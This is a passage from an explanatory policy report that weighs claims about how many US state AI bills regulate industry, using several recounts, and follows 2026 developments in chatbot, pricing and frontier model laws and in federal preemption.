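- California's SB 53, a frontier model law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.
- California's AB 853 bars platforms, from 2027, from knowingly offering generative AI systems that leave required hidden disclosures out of their output.
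- California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.
- Texas's HB 149, besides its ban on intentional discrimination, bars the use of AI to encourage self-harm or crime.

The fifth, in Utah, extended an existing law under which some professionals must tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

The other 21 were narrow. Six covered developers of chatbots that pose as health professionals or act as companions. The remaining 15 covered deployers: five in healthcare, three on chatbots, two each on sexual deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and one each on schools, public utilities and food delivery. The food delivery law requires platforms to let customers reach a human.

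No state enacted an algorithmic discrimination bill in 2025, and Colorado postponed its law until June 2026. Thierer had used bills of this type as one of his two main examples of the danger.

Some of MultiState's classifications are questionable. It listed a Texas law among the deepfake laws without mandates, even though the law gives AI apps and websites 72 hours to remove sexual deepfakes after a reasonable request. It also counted a New Mexico law as a mandate on deployers, although the law only directs the state's nursing board to write standards for AI. Reclassifying a few laws would not change the overall result that most of the year's AI laws placed no duty on AI companies.

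By the final count, states introduced 1,208 bills in 2025 but enacted 144 laws. The number of bills rose by 90% from 2024, while the number of laws rose by 45%. Only 28 of the bills became laws with private-sector mandates, and most of those laws apply to a single trade or product. The laws of 2025 did not come close to creating the hundreds of requirements that Thierer's imagined entrepreneur faced, though they added to earlier laws and a single law can impose several duties.

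### What the other bills would have done

None of this refutes Thierer's claim that most of the bills sought to regulate AI, because enacted laws are not a representative sample of the bills introduced. Of the 1,080 bills in MultiState's August count, 301 were about deepfakes, and 68 of those (23%) had become law. Only 9 of the 83 healthcare bills (11%) had passed, compared with 13 of the 64 bills (20%) on the state's own use of AI. If the three groups do not overlap, fewer than 30 of the remaining 632 bills (under 5%) had passed.

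MultiState calls deepfakes, especially sexual ones, "an easy target", and attributes the low pass rate of other AI bills to disagreement among legislators and resistance from industry. Legislators also removed AI provisions from some bills before passing them, as Arizona and Connecticut did with limits on health insurers' use of AI. A list of enacted laws therefore understates how much regulation legislators proposed. Thierer could reasonably say that the bills he feared most were the ones that failed, though if so, the states stopped most of them on their own.

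A fairer test looks at the bills as legislators introduced them. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) did this in *The State of State AI* for the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data policy. They counted 210 bills in 42 states that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or use AI. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) used a different method and also arrived at a low number, 260 measures for the year by late June, of which 22 had passed.

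About 30% of the Forum's 210 bills concerned government use of AI, including rules that would apply to companies selling to the state. The remaining 147 or so would have regulated industry directly, or about one in eight of the bills on MultiState's November list. About 24 of the 210 dealt with "high-risk" AI or automated decisions, the category that includes bills like Colorado's, and 19 of those never got past introduction.

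Gluck and colleagues found that 20 of the bills, or around 9%, were "enrolled or enacted", meaning that both chambers had passed them. Governors had signed 11 and had yet to decide on nine. Three of the 20, California's SB 7, SB 11 and AB 1064, do not appear among the private-sector mandates in MultiState's November list, so the number that became law was probably lower. The 9% also understates how often industry bills passed both chambers, because the 210 include measures that deal only with government use, while the 20 exclude them. Measured against the 147, the share was nearer 14%.

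Whether "most" state AI bills would regulate AI depends on what counts as regulation. Bans on political deepfakes and limits on police use of facial recognition both regulate uses of AI. If bills like these count, Thierer may well be right. If he means duties that AI companies must meet before any harm occurs, the Forum's figures are strong evidence against his claim. The Forum's filter is somewhat too narrow because it excludes housing bills, and MultiState's list of private-sector mandates includes a New York law against software that helps landlords coordinate rents. But the Forum would have to have missed more than 400 bills that impose such duties for Thierer's claim to be true.

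Frazier and Thierer wrote that most state bills would regulate preemptively "in some fashion", which allows the wider meaning, but their argument about the cost to small companies depends on the narrower one. In his testimony later that month, Thierer said only that "many" of the thousand bills took a "top-down, bureaucratic approach". About 147 industry bills could support that claim.

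## The critics' recounts and the 2026 session

In *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the claim that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills. He was responding to what "people keep saying", not to Thierer in particular. Adler estimated that roughly 40% of the bills were not really about AI. Of the rest, he thought roughly 90% placed no specific requirements on AI developers, and some would help the industry.

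Out of 1,000 bills, the first estimate removes 400 and the second removes 540 of the remaining 600, leaving 60. Adler also estimated that about 80% of state bills fail, so those 60 would produce about 12 laws if they passed at the usual rate. His headline figure covers only frontier AI development, for which he would be surprised if more than "40 or so" bills a year mattered.

These are one person's rounded estimates, and they leave out part of what Thierer objects to. The 60 excludes bills that place duties only on deployers, such as hospitals or employers. The Future of Privacy Forum's count of about 147 industry bills includes them, so it is a fairer measure of his complaint.

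The Consumer Federation of America did name Thierer. On the day of the September 2025 hearing, it published Winters and Weiland's fact-check of his warning about a patchwork dominated by California and New York. Their narrowest figure came from the IAPP, whose list includes only generally applicable bills that cover private organisations. By July 2025 it contained 56 bills, of which six had passed. The total is close to Adler's 60, but this is partly coincidental, because the IAPP's list is not limited to developers and leaves out single-industry bills.

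A broader count by the National Conference of State Legislatures found 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, up from 86 in 2023, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). The 589 include bills from Washington, D.C., and two territories, and a bill can concern the private sector without placing a duty on anyone. Even so, the figure is nearly half of MultiState's total for the year and supports Thierer's case more than any other recount.

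Winters and Weiland also used a database from Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab, which held 1,065 state bills by 11 August 2025. Governors had signed 219 of them, or 21%. MultiState had a similar number of bills that month but only a little over half as many laws, so the two must define an AI law differently. Winters and Weiland treated the other 846 bills in the Vanderbilt database as failures, which was premature because California's and New York's frontier model bills became law later.

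They then sorted the laws by party. States that Donald Trump won in 2024 had introduced 42% of the bills but enacted 62% of the laws, and California ranked only 12th for laws signed. These figures are good evidence against the view that only Democratic states legislate on AI, but they don't answer Thierer's point that one California law can affect companies everywhere. Ranking states by their number of laws gives a law creating a study committee the same weight as one regulating frontier models, the mistake Winters and Weiland had found in the total of 1,000 bills.

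Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, reviewed enacted laws for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Hayden was criticizing the White House and its AI adviser David Sacks, who had cited 1,200 bills and complained of fifty states going in fifty directions. Hayden found that 33 of the 276 AI-related laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 specifically regulated developers or deployers, and that those 33 came from 12 states. This may be an undercount, since MultiState had found 26 such laws in 2025 alone.

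Hayden concluded in the memo that the states largely agreed, because their laws had common aims: transparency, safety, accountability and keeping people in charge of important decisions. But states with common aims can still impose different duties, and Hayden conceded that the laws did not all use the same definitions or language. Hayden did not reject preemption, but favoured a federal law that would let states give children and consumers stronger protection.

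### Differences and contradictions

Adler had also written that if state laws would contradict each other, opponents of state regulation should point to the specific contradictions instead of implying them through the number of bills.

Thierer's complaint that California sets rules for the whole country does not depend on state laws contradicting each other, and the recounts do not affect it. His argument about definitions comes closer to meeting Adler's demand for a contradiction. If states define "developer" or "high-risk" differently, a company has to work out which duties apply to it in each state, and that costs money even when the duties are similar. However, two laws contradict each other only if one requires what the other forbids. The separate state auditors that the 2025 Lawfare article warned of would duplicate work at great expense, but a developer could still obey every law.

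Industry groups have described the problem in similar terms. In December 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology firms, complained of varying "definitions, obligations, and enforcement standards". The summary by Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, cites no two laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Adler's challenge therefore still applies to the word "contradictory", but not to the claim that differences between laws are costly.

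### The executive order and the bills of early 2026

On 11 December 2025, after Republicans failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

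MultiState pointed out that month that an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot override state law by itself. The firm also noted that people had "touted" its large bill total as a reason for preemption, though few of the bills became law. It argued that states could correct their own mistakes, as Colorado had by delaying its law and California had by negotiating a new frontier model bill after the veto of SB 1047. MultiState still preferred one national standard, but Congress had not produced one.

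Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, agreed with the critics about 2025 and with Thierer about what was coming. In *The AI Patchwork Emerges*, a January 2026 issue of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he wrote that the vast majority of the 2025 bills were harmless, such as those that set up study committees or punished people who distributed AI-generated child pornography. In 2026 he found too many substantive bills to cover individually.

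Ball's evidence was more specific than a total, because he named bills that took different approaches to the same subject. Under the heading of "transparency" alone, he described

- a New York bill requiring news organisations to tell their staff and readers when they use generative AI;
- another New York bill requiring developers to publish the web address of every source of their training data;
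- a Missouri bill requiring anyone who shares an image, video or audio file made or altered with AI to label it.

A company could comply with all three, so Ball's examples do not meet Adler's demand either. But they do show that a company that prepared for one kind of transparency law could not expect to be ready for the others.

Ball thought state lawmaking could end in three ways. States might converge on nearly identical laws. They might settle on a few models, with the strictest becoming the national standard, as he said had happened with data privacy. Or they might produce a true patchwork of laws too different to group, which he now considered "perhaps even likely". He was writing two weeks into the year, when most of the bills had not had a vote. He preferred a federal law with broad preemption, which he said would have overridden nearly every bill he described.

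### The "AI Terrible Ten"

In March 2026 Thierer and Logan Kolas, of the American Consumer Institute, wrote *AI Policy Contagion* for R Street. It accompanied a report ranking what they considered the worst regulatory ideas before the states, the "AI Terrible Ten". They began with a new total of more than 1,500 bills with "an artificial intelligence (AI) nexus", but wrote that the spread of the worst ideas from state to state was "more worrying than the volume of bills".

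This was a better argument than the number of bills, since readers could check whether a particular idea had spread. Thierer and Kolas put algorithmic discrimination bills at the top of their list. They also objected to Florida's proposed "AI Bill of Rights", which had inspired a similar proposal in Louisiana, and to New York's decision to follow California in regulating frontier models. Finally, they cited a California rule requiring large platforms to label AI-generated content. Governor Newsom had asked legislators to fix the rule before it took effect, but similar proposals had already appeared in New York, Florida and Virginia.

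The examples weaken the complaint about a patchwork, because states that copy a law make their rules more alike. The objection then has to be that the rule is bad wherever it applies. Thierer and Kolas also described "buyer's remorse" among politicians, citing Colorado's long effort to scale back its law and Newsom's request for a fix. Those cases support their view that the laws were rushed, but also MultiState's view that states can correct them.

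Thierer and Kolas divided the problem into several patchworks. The best known concerned chatbots and algorithmic pricing, the use of software to set prices. They argued that each state's chatbot law had its own definitions and compliance rules, and that laws written for text-based products would suit later products poorly. A required notice that the user is talking to AI might interrupt a tool that helps someone with hearing loss. They also counted more than 50 pricing proposals in 2025. They still wanted Congress to act because they thought the administration could not solve the problem alone. In the meantime, they recommended using existing law and ALEC's model bills.

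The chatbot laws enacted that spring and summer are the best test of this argument. In June, MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026) counted 12 states with laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to form emotional relationships with users, and described a "regulatory consensus". The laws generally required chatbots to disclose that they were AI, respond to signs of suicidal thinking and give minors extra protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) called the same field "increasingly fragmented".

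Both descriptions are partly right. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) found that most of the year's chatbot laws built on those of California and New York, but that Republican-backed bills were more likely to require age checks and parental supervision. Enforcement also differs. Engine, a group that advocates for startups, notes in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that Oregon lets individuals sue chatbot companies.

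Engine also reports the closest thing to a contradiction between state laws. It says Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, while other states allow companion chatbots with safeguards. A company could not offer the same product in Tennessee and in those states, although it could obey both sets of laws by staying out of Tennessee. The example should be treated with caution because MultiState's weekly summaries for the year mention no such ban. If Engine is right, this is the kind of specific conflict that Adler wanted critics to name.

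State laws on pricing also shared aims but set different rules. New York already required companies to disclose algorithmic pricing, and in 2026 Maryland became the first state to ban "surveillance pricing", which means setting prices based on an individual's personal data. According to MultiState, such laws typically stop companies from using the data to raise prices but allow discounts and loyalty schemes. A nationwide retailer could follow the ban everywhere, but would then have to give up a practice that most states allowed.

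### More bills, fewer laws

A copy of MultiState's tracker that Longterm Wiki saved on 20 March 2026 shows 1,561 AI-related bills in 45 states. This fits Thierer's total of more than 1,500 and is 29% above MultiState's count for all of 2025. Part of the increase may come from bills carried over from the previous year. According to MultiState, 23 of the 44 states in the second year of a two-year session allow this.

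Although there were more bills, slightly fewer became law. Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. The centre's counts differ somewhat from MultiState's, but they are comparable from one year to the next. The decline is strong evidence against using the number of bills to measure how much regulation companies face.

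Babwah Brennen thought federal pressure might explain why fewer states had acted, and why many chose child safety, a subject the executive order had said the federal government should leave to the states. The July figures also did not include California's busiest months. By the end of September, Newsom had signed several AI bills, including one requiring a person to review dismissals driven by AI. MultiState called the result the nation's most comprehensive regulatory framework for AI, which supports Thierer's worry about California more than any national total does.

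Algorithmic discrimination bills did not spread as Thierer and Kolas had feared. New York's Senate passed one, but Babwah Brennen described the "near total collapse" of broad protections of this kind. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law, the Justice Department joined the case, and a court paused enforcement before the law took effect. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 189, which repealed and replaced the law.

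The new law, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. According to MultiState, draft rules for it would require companies to tell people about adverse outcomes in areas such as hiring and housing, and to offer human review. The original law, which Thierer had used as his main warning since 2024, never took effect in that form. Colorado's legislators had been trying to soften the original long before the lawsuit, but it is hard to credit the state alone with the correction given the federal pressure.

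Frontier model laws have spread, but so far without the conflicting standards that Thierer predicted. New York enacted the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, requiring safety frameworks and reports of incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). Engine found that amendments had brought the act close to California's SB 53. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* reports that the RAISE Act's requirements begin in January 2027 for model makers with revenue above $500 million. Small startups would therefore not have to comply directly.

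Illinois then enacted SB 315, which follows the other two laws but also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. The bill passed with nearly unanimous support, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California has since passed its own measures to recognise and register auditors, so the Lawfare article's warning about different auditors in different states could still come true. That depends largely on whether each state accepts audits done for the others.

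OpenAI, which had opposed earlier bills of this kind, endorsed the Illinois one. It called the approach "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. By September lobbyists were asking for state laws to be consistent instead of trying to stop them altogether, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*. Thierer was right that a few states could make national policy. For frontier models, the result looks more like the second of Ball's three outcomes than a patchwork.

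### Federal preemption in December 2026

A year after the executive order, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. In September MultiState judged the administration's threats ineffective, saying the Commerce Department had missed its deadlines and there had been no lawsuits. However, the Justice Department had joined xAI's case against Colorado, which replaced its law before any court ruled on the merits.

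The White House published a framework in March 2026 asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Members of both parties criticised it. Obernolte and Trahan also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would stop states from placing new obligations on developers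 for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers, protect minors and enforce laws that apply to everyone.

That resembles the part of Thierer's September 2025 plan that would make frontier models a federal matter, but it would let states require deployers to audit their systems for bias. A summary that Trahan published on 19 November differs more from the plan because it calls for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws and let more protective ones stand. Companies would get a national minimum, but California or Illinois could still set the standard companies follow in practice.

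Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, when many state legislatures will also begin new sessions. Texas legislators had filed more than 30 AI-related bills by 20 November.
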